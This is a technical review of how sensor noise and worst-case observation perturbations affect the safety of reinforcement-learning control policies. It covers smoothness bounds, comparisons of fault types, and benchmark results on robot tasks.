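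Most of the excess comes from the one-step bound, which in effect assumes that the system may never recover after one wrong action. Its term γ/(1 − γ), which is 199 here, is the cost of violating the constraint on every future step. The episode bound repeats this assumption at each step and adds a correction for the different states that a disturbed policy visits, which isn't needed when the calculation already uses the worst state. Multiplying the worst one-step loss by the 200 discounted steps gives a valid bound of about 4,000, which is far smaller but still twenty times the maximum possible cost.

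### Smoothness

The form of the bounds is more useful than their numerical values. *L* and ε appear only as a product, so halving *L*, the policy's sensitivity to its input, improves the guarantee as much as halving ε, the sensor error.

Engineers usually measure this sensitivity with a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) distinguishes a global constant, which holds everywhere, from local ones, which hold near a particular state. High sensitivity is a familiar problem on real robots. According to *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), even slight observation noise can trigger extreme actions that lead to oscillation and loss of control.

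*L* = 1 may be optimistic. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports constants measured for trained policies on three robot manipulation tasks. The averages ranged from about 0.2 to 1.9 on two of the tasks, and from about 11 to 15 on the third, a kitchen task. These constants measure how far the action moves, whereas *L* in Liu and colleagues' bounds measures how much the action probabilities change. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a single action, *L* is about 0.4 times the action constant divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so *L* and the action constant are roughly equal when the standard deviation is 0.4. At that noise level, a policy like those for the kitchen task would have an *L* of about 13, and even the one-step bound would exceed 200.

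As a policy becomes less random, *L* grows, and for a deterministic policy it is infinite unless the policy always takes the same action. Developers often switch off the randomness when they deploy a policy, and the bounds then provide no guarantee, even if the actions change very smoothly with the input.

A policy can also be too smooth. The smoothest possible policy has *L* = 0, so its actions don't depend on its sensor readings. Sensor errors can't affect it, but it can't respond to an obstacle either. The paper on aligning actions points out that a single global limit on *L* can exclude the best policy. A robot close to its speed limit may need to react sharply to a small change in measured speed, but a small measurement error is also most likely to cause a violation near that limit.

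### Distance from danger and the ability to recover

Liu and colleagues infer from the *p*ₛ term that a safe policy should stay away from unsafe states. The advice is sound, but the term hardly supports it. In the example, *p*ₛ contributes 0.01 to a bound of 19.9, so moving the robot far enough from danger to make *p*ₛ zero would reduce the bound by about 0.05%.

The benefit of distance becomes clear when the pessimistic assumption is dropped. Suppose the developer knows that no single action from state *s* can lead to a state with an expected future cost above 5. Replacing the 199 with 0.995 × 5 reduces the one-step bound from 19.9 to about 0.5. The bound therefore depends on how much harm can follow from one wrong action, including harm many steps later. A robot with room to correct its mistakes has a low future cost after almost any action.

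The bound on lost reward that Ying and colleagues prove takes account of this. It depends on the value function range, which is the difference between the expected future reward in the best state and in the worst state. Write *W* for this range, *R*ₘ for the largest reward on one step in absolute value, and *D* for the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the disturbance. The change in total reward is then at most:

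γ*DW* / (1 − γ) + 2*DR*ₘ / (1 − γ)

The first term, which represents harm on later steps, disappears if every state has the same value. Only the effect of each wrong action on the immediate reward then remains. Controlling the range of state values is the theoretical motivation for the CPPO algorithm.

A small range of reward is not evidence of safety, because speeding doesn't lower the reward. But the proof doesn't require the quantity to be a reward, so the same inequality holds for a safety cost. With *D* = 0.05 and the other values from the example, the added cost is at most 9.95*W* + 20, where *W* is now the range of expected future cost. This is below 200 if *W* is less than about 18, so here a bound on the whole episode can be informative without unrealistically small errors. That condition is hard to meet because the range covers every possible state, including ones the robot would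 normally never visit, and a single state with no way back to safety can push *W* close to 200. The bound is therefore most useful for systems that can recover from almost anything, such as a robot that only has to slow down.

### Other ways to bound the harm

*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) relies on the smoothness of the system instead of the policy. It considers a policy that would be optimal with perfect observations but receives an estimate of the state and treats it as exact. It compares this policy's cost with that of the best policy that has the same imperfect observations. If the dynamics and the cost change in proportion to changes in the state, the difference between the two policies' costs grows at most in proportion to the estimation error, even if the first policy's actions change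 abruptly.

The usual safety cost doesn't meet this condition. It jumps from 0 to 1 as the robot crosses its speed limit, so an arbitrarily small change in the state can change the cost by 1. A cost that rises gradually as the robot approaches the limit would fit better and, like Hao's proximity penalty, would also favour policies that keep a margin below the limit. Even then, the result only covers minimising a single cost, not maximising a reward under a separate cost limit.

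*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts with a particular policy and an acceptable loss of performance, and calculates the largest change in the observation probabilities that keeps the loss within that amount. The worst-case loss never falls as the allowed change grows, so the algorithm can approximate the answer by repeatedly narrowing an interval. The result only has to hold for that policy, not for every policy with the same *L*, but the calculation needs an explicit model of the system and its sensors. Without such a model, a developer can estimate the tolerance by increasing the disturbance in a simulator until the safety cost passes its limit.

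## Gaussian noise as a model of sensor error

A disturbance test needs a model of sensor error, and most tests use Gaussian noise, which adds a new random error at every step. Real sensors produce this kind of noise, but they also produce errors that last for seconds or hours. These can be more dangerous because a controller can't average them away.

### Why testers choose it

A sensor reading contains many small errors from sources such as heat in the electronics, vibration and rounding. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent errors is roughly Gaussian, even if the individual errors aren't. Gu and colleagues defend using random noise on similar grounds, since it occurs everywhere in sensors and mechanical hardware.

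Gaussian noise also fits the Kalman filter, which many robots already use to process their sensor readings. The filter predicts the state from a model of the motion and corrects the prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If a system is linear and all its errors are Gaussian and independent over time, no other method has a smaller average squared error. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that won races against three human champions and uses a Kalman filter to combine two estimates of its position. An engineer who has set up such a filter has already specified a standard deviation for each sensor, and a disturbance test can reuse those values.

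Gaussian noise is also practical for testing because a single number, σ, sets its strength, so a tester can plot the safety cost against σ. Generating the noise takes almost no computation, and the tester can reuse a random seed to give two policies exactly the same errors. Gaussian noise also makes some safety guarantees easier to prove.

### Adding the noise

At each step, the simulator draws a separate error for every coordinate of the true state and adds it before the policy receives the observation. It still calculates the reward and safety cost from the true state.

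The main alternative in Gu and colleagues' benchmark is uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between two limits. Uniform noise between −0.52 and 0.52 has a standard deviation of 0.3, the same as the Gaussian noise in their Walker2d experiment, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. A 1,000-step episode with 17 coordinates needs 17,000 draws. On average, about 46 of them exceed 0.9 in magnitude and one exceeds 1.2, so a rare violation under Gaussian noise may come from a single extreme draw. Uniform noise is a better match for a sensor with a guaranteed tolerance. Proofs that assume a maximum error also apply to uniform noise but not to Gaussian noise.

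Uniform noise shifts readings in one direction, as well as scattering them, if both its limits are on the same side of zero. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with the Ant robot, which compared a language model's alterations with random ones, the uniform noise ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. By the paper's formula, this raises each disturbed reading by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the "random" disturbance was mostly a systematic shift.

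### One σ for different units

In Walker2d, for example, a single σ for every coordinate is hard to interpret because the coordinates have different units, and an error of 0.3 means something different in each. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* lists the units of all 17 coordinates in the default observation.

| Coordinates | Number | Unit | What an error of 0.3 amounts to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
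| Torso height | 1 | Metres | A quarter of the robot's starting height of 1.25 m |
| Torso and joint angles | 7 | Radians | 17 degrees |
| Torso velocities | 2 | Metres per second | 15% of a speed limit of 2 m/s |
| Rotation rates of torso and joints | 7 | Radians per second | 0.14 degrees of extra rotation over one time step |

When a robot is standing at its starting height, noise with σ = 0.3 puts about one height reading in 15 below 0.8 m, the point at which the simulator treats the robot as having fallen. The noise on the angles is even less realistic. Noise alone typically makes two successive angle readings differ by 0.42 radians, and a joint would have to spin at more than eight revolutions per second to move that far in one 0.008-second time step.

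The noise on the rotation rates, 0.3 radians per second, is small compared with the robot's movements but far larger than a good sensor produces. Project Aria's *IMU Noise Model*, which describes the inertial sensors in a pair of research glasses, gives a noise of about 0.0015 radians per second for a gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation rate. The noise in the test is about 200 times larger.

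The length of the whole error also grows with the number of coordinates, even if every sensor is equally accurate. Across *d* coordinates, it is typically about σ√*d*, which is 1.24 for Walker2d and 0.6 for a system with four coordinates. The largest of Walker2d's 17 individual errors is typically about 0.62. A tester could therefore describe the same noise as having size 0.3, 0.62 or 1.24, which causes confusion when comparing it with a worst-case perturbation of a stated size. The length also combines metres with radians, so it has no physical meaning unless the tester first rescales the coordinates.

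Errors in some coordinates do much more harm than errors in others. *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained PPO on three simple balancing and swinging tasks with Gaussian noise on selected coordinates. Large noise was most harmful when it affected critical angles or velocities, and performance on one of the tasks hardly dropped.

A better approach is to set σ separately for each coordinate, based on its sensor's error. If the error of sensor *i* has a measured standard deviation of *e*ᵢ, the test uses σᵢ = *k* × *e*ᵢ. The tester still has only one number to vary, *k*. Setting *k* = 1 gives the expected noise, and *k* = 2 doubles its standard deviation.

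Without data on a sensor's error, a tester can scale the noise to the spread of the signal. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) does this for a controller that acts on the flow of a fluid past a cylinder and reads only the lift force. The lift had a standard deviation of about 0.17, so noise levels of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 were 12%, 29% and 59% of that. The frozen controller started from the same conditions at each level, and the strongest noise reduced its benefit by about 5%. The percentages show how large the noise was relative to the signal's variation, but not whether a real sensor would be that noisy, since a sensor's error may be unrelated to how much the signal varies.

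### Independent and persistent errors

If a sensor makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 50 errors is typically about 0.3/√50 = 0.04. If the sensor instead always reads 0.3 too high, the average error over 50 steps is 0.3. Nobody could tell these two sensors apart from a single reading, but they affect a machine very differently.

A machine with some inertia averages out independent errors because its position depends on the sum of many commands, and commands that are slightly too strong largely cancel those that are slightly too weak. A policy that remembers past readings can also average out these errors, but neither inertia nor memory helps with a constant error.

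Many real errors are partly correlated from one step to the next. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, the average over 50 steps is typically about 0.17, four times as large as with independent errors. A Kalman filter produces correlated errors even from independent sensor noise, because each estimate builds on the previous one. In the simplest case, a filter that gives each new reading a weight of 0.1 leaves estimation errors with a correlation of 0.9 from step to step. This weakens the argument that Gaussian noise is realistic because Kalman filters assume it, since the assumption is about the sensor readings and the policy usually receives the filter's estimate instead.

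In *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations*, Zhang, Peng and Bai (2025) compared noise and bias on a simulated satellite that has to point its antenna to within 10 degrees of a target. They trained a separate controller for each fault with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that encourages varied actions. The controller succeeded with independent gyroscope noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second, but performed badly with a constant bias drawn at the start of each episode from a distribution with the same standard deviation.

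They also tested drift, in which the bias starts at zero and changes by a small random amount at each step. After *T* seconds, its typical size is a drift parameter multiplied by √*T*. The controller coped only with the smallest of three settings, 0.0001, at which the bias typically reaches 0.005 degrees per second over a 2,500-second run. At 0.001 it reaches 0.05, half the size of the independent noise that the controller tolerated.

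The authors attribute the failure to a lack of examples to learn from, since the controller met a new noise value at every step but only one new bias per episode. This fits another of their results, in which a misalignment of 15 to 21 degrees in the satellite's attitude reading didn't stop a controller from reaching the target, presumably because the misalignment was the same in every training episode. A persistent error is hardest to handle when its value is unknown in advance, as it usually is on a real machine. However, the controller with the gyroscope bias still had accurate attitude readings, and a conventional controller could probably have used them to hold the antenna slightly off target. Part of the failure may therefore be due to the training rather than the bias.

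In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), a robot hand's policy was trained with 1 cm of noise in an object's estimated position, and its performance stayed above 60% with 3 cm of noise. But on a syringe task, adding a large constant offset to the noise made the policy perform worse than one that relied only on the hand's joint sensors. A camera calibration error could cause such an offset.

### What real sensors do

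Project Aria divides the random error of an inertial sensor into white noise that is independent from one reading to the next, a bias set when the device starts up, and a bias that wanders slowly. For one of the accelerometers, the white noise has a standard deviation of 0.016 m/s² per reading, nearly 60 times the measured bias instability of about 0.00027 m/s².

The order reverses when a robot adds up accelerations to estimate its speed. The speed error from white noise grows with the square root of time, while the error from a constant bias grows in proportion to time. If the bias stays at 0.00027 m/s² and no other sensor corrects the estimate, the two errors are equal after about 10 seconds. After ten minutes, white noise has added about 0.02 m/s and the bias about 0.16 m/s. These figures leave out the start-up bias, which would add to the total.

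Even this three-part model is only approximate. The engineers analysed 24 hours of recordings and still couldn't measure the wandering bias with confidence. They attribute this to real sensors not fitting the model very well, and they adjust that part by hand.

Lists of sensor faults include many that aren't noise. *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* includes constant offsets, drift, sensors that stop or stick, and readings that are correct only within a limited range. *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations* uses industrial data to sort errors into delays, offsets and stuck readings. *CAFD*, a method for diagnosing sensor faults, treats extra Gaussian noise as one of several faults.

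| Fault | What the policy receives |
| --- | --- |
| Bias | The true value plus a constant |
| Drift | The true value plus an error that changes slowly |
| Correlated error | The true value plus an error similar to the last one, or one that depends on the machine's situation |
| Delay | An old value |
| Dropout | No value, or a placeholder such as zero |
| Stuck reading | The same value at every step |
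| Heavy tails | Mostly small errors, with occasional very large ones |

Some of these faults are most serious when the machine is closest to danger. A delay causes a position error roughly equal to speed times delay. Swift takes 40 milliseconds to react to its sensors, and a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 1.1 metres in that time. The same delay causes no position error when the drone hovers, whereas simulated Gaussian noise is usually the same size at any speed. A stuck reading can be even worse. If a robot speeds up whenever its measured speed is below 1.95 m/s and the sensor sticks at 1.90, the robot will keep trying to speed up.

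Heavy tails are easy to miss because they barely show in the standard deviation. Suppose 99% of a sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is 0.32, close to the value in the Walker2d test. But an error larger than 2 occurs about once in 200 readings, whereas Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would produce one about once in 4 billion.

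Camera-based position estimates have errors that depend on what the machine is doing. *AlphaPilot*, a paper on drone racing, explains that fast flight makes visual features hard to track from one image to the next, which causes substantial drift. To model such errors, Kaufmann and colleagues recorded Swift's own estimates during real flights alongside accurate positions from a motion-capture system. They fitted a statistical model to the differences and trained the policy further with errors simulated from that model. They call their measured error models instrumental in making the policy work on the real drone. The model for the estimation errors, a Gaussian process, still relies on normal distributions, but it does not treat errors as independent, so errors in similar situations can be similar.

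Structured faults aren't always worse than noise. In *Learning to Fly* (2026), noise in the visual input reduced the reward of four drone controllers by 25% to 39%, while occasional loss of the visual input had little effect. Both disturbances had a strength setting of 0.2, but that doesn't make them equally severe. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026), a building controller made more wrong decisions as its sensors drifted, but carbon dioxide exceeded its limit only slightly more than with perfect sensors. Air quality changes slowly, so later decisions can probably make up for a wrong one.

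The building study also tested a filter that smoothed the readings by taking the median of the last three. The filter added about 30 minutes of lag to a controller that acts every 15 minutes, and the controller's decisions got worse. A developer who tests only with Gaussian noise might choose a controller that heavily smooths its readings, which would do well in the test and then react too late in use.

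### Five disturbances on a cart-pole

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) compares several shapes of error on the same policies in the simulator safe-control-gym. In the main task, cart-pole, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The policy observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rotation rate.

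The tests covered four algorithms trained without disturbances: the standard algorithms PPO and SAC, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), and RAP. RARL trains a policy against an adversary that tries to destabilise it, and RAP extends RARL by using a population of adversaries. Each test consisted of 25 episodes of up to 250 steps, all starting from the same state. The score at each step was 1 for perfect control and fell towards 0 as the system moved away from its target. Each episode's score was the average over the steps it lasted, so ending early didn't directly reduce it.

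| Disturbance to the observations | Shape | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White noise | A new random error at every step | All four algorithms held up well |
| Impulse | An error lasting two steps | No significant effect, even at very high values |
| Step | A constant error that begins after two steps | A large drop even at low values |
| Sawtooth wave | An error that rises steadily, drops back and repeats | The score quickly fell to zero |
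| Triangle wave | An error that rises and falls steadily and repeats | The score fell even earlier |

The persistence of the errors most likely explains this pattern. The policies tolerated errors that were brief or changed at random, but failed when errors lasted. Error size doesn't explain the difference, because a step of height 0.3 has the same root-mean-square size as white noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a sawtooth or triangle wave that peaks at 0.3 has a root-mean-square size about 40% smaller.

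A lasting sensor error is so harmful in the cart-pole because it drives the cart steadily in one direction. If the angle sensor has a bias of 0.3 radians, a policy that keeps the measured angle at zero holds the pole at a tilt of 0.3 radians. To stop the pole from falling further, the cart has to accelerate constantly at about 3 m/s², which takes it 6 metres along the track in two seconds. Independent noise of the same size makes the cart jitter but does not cause this sustained acceleration.

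Brief disturbances to the observations were harmless, apparently because the few wrong actions that followed a two-step false reading were not enough to lose control of the pole. But a two-step push on the pole, or a two-step error in the cart's commanded force, caused dramatic failures once it was strong enough.

The algorithms designed for robustness did no better overall than the standard ones. With a step error in the observations, PPO did best, although SAC was slightly ahead when the error was small. SAC failed sooner as the error grew.

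Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO and RAP with different levels of white noise. The policies trained without noise nearly always did best, even in noisy tests. Training with noisy observations was especially harmful, reducing the test score to almost zero. They suggest that the policies couldn't learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and the noise at the same time. This conflicts with Gu and colleagues' results on HalfCheetah, where noise did most harm to policies trained without it. The amount of noise may partly explain the conflict. In *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, small amounts of noise during training often had little effect, while large amounts substantially reduced performance.

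Training on varied physical systems worked better. In a supplementary test with noise in both observations and actions, ordinary PPO had an average tracking error of 2.5, compared with 0.18 without disturbances. PPO trained on carts and poles of widely varying sizes and masses had an error of 0.35 in the same test. The error for ordinary PPO has a spread of ±6, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the average.

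These experiments test ordinary and robust reinforcement learning on a task with no separate safety cost. They are good evidence that the shape of an error matters, but they do not measure how often a safe RL policy would break its constraint.

### Camera faults on Safety-Gymnasium

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, simulated camera failures on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks that have a safety cost. A simple robot or a small car uses three overlapping camera views to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The faults were Gaussian noise in the pixels, random changes in brightness or contrast (jitter), glare that whitens the whole image, and blocked regions.

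The agents used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict what will happen next and trains its policy on those predictions. One agent trained on clean images, another on data that included Gaussian noise, and a third with randomly masked cameras. The paper's own method measures how far each camera's image departs from the prediction, called surprise, and leaves out cameras with abnormally high surprise.

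The method kept the highest scores across the simulated failures. The safety result is weaker, since the paper describes the method's ratio of score to cost only as competitive. The ratio is also a poor measure of safety. An agent with a score of 10 and a cost of 20 meets a cost limit of 25, but doubling both numbers exceeds the limit without changing the ratio. At least one camera always worked normally, so the test doesn't show what happens when a machine's only sensor fails.

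In the paper's experiments on CARLA, a driving simulator, the agent trained with Gaussian noise was more stable under moderate Gaussian noise but still got noticeably worse as more sensors failed. The paper's method did about as well under Gaussian noise without having trained on it, and had its clearest advantage under glare and jitter.

A smaller CARLA experiment with a single camera gives more direct evidence that Gaussian noise can't stand in for other faults. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise Gaussian noise and used it to decide which images the driving agent should ignore. They compared it with a rule that ignored images with high surprise. With 75% of the images corrupted, the average driving scores were:

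| Fault | Classifier trained on Gaussian noise | Surprise rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked regions | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringing | −188 | 106 |
| Jitter | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier was the better choice for Gaussian noise and blocked regions but much worse for the other faults, though the scores varied widely, especially under glare. A developer who had tested only with Gaussian noise would have picked the classifier. In the main single-camera experiments, corrupting a larger share of images tended to do more harm than making the corruption more intense. This fits the cart-pole results, since a larger share leaves the agent with fewer good images to help it recover.

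### When Gaussian noise is a fair test

Gaussian noise is a fair test if it resembles the errors in the observations that the policy receives. These errors should average close to zero within each run, since averaging across runs can hide a bias that changes sign from one start-up to the next. Successive errors should be nearly independent, and very large ones should be rare. The value of σ for each coordinate should come from measurements. A position sensor that feeds the policy directly may meet these conditions, but an estimate of speed or position from a filter often won't.

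Gaussian noise is usually too mild a test when real errors of the same size persist over time, especially if the machine smooths out rapid changes. It is too harsh when σ is far above the sensor's own error, as it probably was for Walker2d's joint angles, and a failure at that level is weak evidence against the policy. Gaussian noise also doesn't reproduce the pattern of errors caused by delays, stuck readings and glare. Raising σ doesn't solve this, because larger independent errors make a controller's actions more erratic, while a stuck sensor can make it repeat the same mistake.

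Ranking faults by safety cost may give a different order from ranking them by lost reward, because whether a bias is dangerous can depend on its direction. A speed sensor that reads too low can make a robot break its speed limit, while one that reads too high only slows the robot down and reduces its reward. Gaussian noise makes the reading too high and too low equally often, so a tester who replaces it with a bias has to test both directions.

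## Measured safety under random noise and worst-case perturbation

Gu and colleagues recommended disturbance testing in 2025 but did not measure how much safety a trained policy loses when its observations contain errors. Liu and colleagues had already measured this loss by training safe policies without noise, freezing them, disturbing their observations, and recording both reward and safety cost. They compared random errors with errors chosen to do harm, and the same policies sometimes passed one test but failed the other.

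### The six tasks

The policies controlled three simulated robots: a car, a drone and the four-legged Ant. In the Run task, a robot earns reward for travelling fast between two boundaries, and its safety cost rises when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a large circle that lies partly outside a safe zone, and each step outside the zone adds 1 to the cost. Each robot learned both tasks, giving six combinations, such as Car-Run and Ant-Circle.

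All the policies were trained with Stooke and colleagues' improved version of PPO-Lagrangian, with a cost limit of 5 per episode. Liu and colleagues trained five policies per combination and ran 50 test episodes with each, so every figure is an average over 250 episodes. Each disturbed reading stayed within a distance ε of its true value, where ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the Ant.

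The random test drew each reading uniformly from that range instead of using Gaussian noise. Its errors had a standard deviation of about 0.029 for the car and 0.014 for the other robots, compared with 0.3 in the Walker2d experiment. The noise was probably much milder than in that experiment, although the two studies used different robots and units.

### Worst-case perturbations

A worst-case perturbation is the observation error, within a stated size, that does most harm to safety. Liu and colleagues looked for one with two different objectives. For a policy π with a faulty sensor ν, they are:

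- **Cost-maximising:** the ν that makes C(π∘ν) as large as possible
- **Reward-maximising:** the ν that makes R(π∘ν) as large as possible

One attacker maximizes the agent's cost and the other maximizes its reward, and both must keep every reading within ε of its true value. Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed rule with no randomness can reach each maximum, so random noise within the same range can never have a higher average cost than the true worst case.

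The policies trained without noise had these average safety costs:

| Task | Steps per episode | No noise | Random noise | Cost-maximising | Reward-maximising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.16 | 16.66 | 184.04 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.0 | 20.53 | 79.0 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 1.3 | 2.24 | 65.56 | 120.68 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 1.32 | 29.56 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 4.55 | 14.26 | 24.14 | 20.01 |
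| Ant-Circle | 300 | 4.47 | 4.86 | 67.43 | 80.59 |

Without noise, all six average costs are under the limit of 5. Random noise pushes the four for the car and drone policies over it, so even this simple test would have detected these violations before deployment. The Ant policies pass the random test on both tasks, but their costs rise above 65 under the cost-maximising perturbation.

The pass on Ant-Run is clear, but the pass on Ant-Circle is too narrow to be conclusive. The standard deviation across Ant-Circle episodes was 8.59, so the average of 4.86 has a standard error of at least 0.5, and the true average could easily be above 5.

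Videos are a poor substitute for these averages. On their project website, Liu and colleagues show an untreated Car-Circle policy under several disturbances and describe it as performing well under random noise. In the paper's measurements, the average cost for the same task and noise is nearly six times the limit.

The cost-maximising figures are only lower bounds on the worst case. On Car-Circle, the perturbation chosen to maximise reward caused more than twice as much cost as the one chosen to maximise cost. If the search for maximum cost had been exact, no other perturbation of the same size could have caused more. The search relied on learned estimates of future cost, which can be wrong. An exact worst-case test would support a guarantee, but a policy that passes an approximate one may still have a weakness that the search missed.

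### Why random errors do less harm

Random errors in different readings partly cancel, whereas a worst-case perturbation makes their effects add up. Suppose a robot has 17 readings, like Walker2d, and an error in any of them changes its speed command by the same multiple of that error. If all 17 errors have their maximum size ε and the most harmful sign, they add up to 17ε. With uniform noise, the sum has a standard deviation of ε × √(17/3), or about 2.4ε. Random noise would reach half the worst-case effect in fewer than one in 5,000 steps.

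If only one reading influences the action, random noise has more than half the worst-case effect in the harmful direction on a quarter of all steps. The gap between the two tests should therefore tend to grow with the number of readings that influence the action. The Ant results fit this explanation, since a robot with four jointed legs has more to sense than a car. However, the robots also differ in many other ways.

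*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes a similar relationship for image classifiers. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines the distance to the nearest error. A tester could then estimate the worst case from random trials, but may be unable to run enough of them. In one of the paper's calculations, with σ = 0.6, the nearest harmful perturbation is more than 5 units away only if the error rate under noise is below 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low to confirm with any practical number of random trials.

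The safety gap between random noise and worst-case perturbation also widens over time, because a worst-case perturbation, unlike independent noise, can keep pushing a robot towards danger for a whole episode. On Car-Run, the cost under the cost-maximising perturbation hardly varied between episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.67, so the car probably passed the speed limit soon after starting and stayed above it.

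### Reward can rise as safety falls

Testers can look for danger by searching for observation errors that increase the reward, even though higher reward is also the goal of training. An error that raises the reward far enough turns a safe policy into a tempting one, which breaks the cost limit. In the Run task, the agent earns the extra reward by speeding.

The Car-Run policies show how little the reward reveals. Liu and colleagues also tested a perturbation that aimed to lower the reward:

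| Disturbance on Car-Run | Reward | Safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 561 | 0.16 |
| Reward-minimising | 497 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 553 | 16.66 |
| Cost-maximising | 625 | 184.04 |
| Reward-maximising | 625 | 184.08 |

The disturbance that reduced the reward most caused no violations, because it slowed the car and kept it under the speed limit. Ranking these disturbances by lost reward would therefore reverse their order of danger.

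Choosing errors to lower the reward had little effect on safety in the other tasks where Liu and colleagues tried it. On Ant-Circle, it removed more than half of the reward, and the average cost was 1.17. But a large loss of reward can also come with a higher cost. Another test chose the error that most changed the policy's action probabilities, without regard to reward or cost. On Drone-Circle, this reduced the reward from 707 to 265 and raised the cost from 4.55 to 42.04. On Car-Circle, it also cut the reward by more than half, but the cost was only 4.91, far below the 29.56 under random noise.

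Restricting that last disturbance to states with a high expected future cost raised the Car-Circle cost from 4.91 to 21.85, so an error of the same size does more harm near the boundary.

Ordinary random noise can also leave the reward intact. On Drone-Run, the average reward barely changed, from 346.1 to 346.7, while the safety cost rose from 0 to 20.53. Liu and colleagues point out that operators can often monitor speed and progress easily but may have no sign of a safety problem until the machine hits something.

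### Training under noise

Liu and colleagues also trained policies to withstand disturbances, one group with random noise in its observations and another with worst-case perturbations that they updated as the policy improved. They increased the size of the perturbations gradually because a strong disturbance at the start can prevent a policy from exploring.

A third group used SA-PPOL, which adapts a method from ordinary reinforcement learning. It collects experience with accurate observations but penalises any change that a disturbed observation would cause in the policy's action probabilities, to encourage a smoother policy.

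On Car-Run, the results were:

| Training | Reward without noise | Cost under random noise | Cost-maximising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disturbance | 561 | 16.66 | 184.04 |
| Random noise | 557 | 1.0 | 183.78 |
| SA-PPOL | 534 | 0.0 | 13.77 |
| Cost-maximising perturbation | 506 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reward-maximising perturbation | 498 | 0.0 | 0.02 |

Training on random noise made the policy safer under random noise but left the worst case almost unchanged. A developer who trained and tested with the same random noise would have seen the cost fall from 16.66 to 1.0 and might have concluded that the policy was robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already warned that policies robust to random sensor noise could still fail on errors chosen by an algorithm.

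Testing with a single worst-case search can also make a policy look safer than it is. The noise-trained policies for Drone-Run had a cost of 0.04 under the cost-maximising perturbation but 33.31 under the reward-maximising one.

Worst-case training gave the best protection, at a price that varied widely. These are the results for policies trained against the cost-maximising perturbation:

| Task | Reward after ordinary training | Reward after worst-case training | Cost-maximising test | Reward-maximising test |
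| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 3.0 | 13.48 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 2.21 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 1.44 | 8.99 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 0.88 | 11.16 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

The policies met the cost limit of 5 on every task when tested against the kind of perturbation used in their training. They exceeded it on five of the six tasks under the reward-maximising perturbation. Their costs were still mostly far below those of policies without this training, so the training clearly helped, but calling them safe in the worst case would overstate the result. The loss of reward ranged from 10% on Car-Run to 56% on Drone-Circle.

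*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) uses an example that helps explain the lost reward. An agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better when the agent can see clearly, but the wide one may be the sensible choice in fog. Smoothing the agent's steering isn't enough, because the agent needs to choose a different route. Some of the reward lost in worst-case training may similarly come from choosing a safer plan, which has no benefit if the disturbance never occurs.

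### Why smoothness was not enough

SA-PPOL kept most of its reward but exceeded the cost limit on all six tasks under the cost-maximising perturbation. On Car-Circle, its cost was 126.3, more than three times that of the untreated policies.

The method has a theoretical basis. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct and tighten the bound behind it. If *D* is the average distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the worst-case error, and *R*ₘ is the largest reward on one step in absolute value, the total reward falls by at most:

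2*R*ₘ*D* / (1 − γ)²

With the discount factor of 0.995 that Liu and colleagues used, the bound is 80,000 × *R*ₘ*D*. The discounted reward can't fall by more than 400 × *R*ₘ in any case, so the bound gives no information unless *D* is below 0.005. Reducing *D* is reasonable, but a policy can become much smoother and still be far from any useful guarantee. The bound also concerns reward, and SA-PPOL's penalty treats harmless and dangerous changes of action alike.

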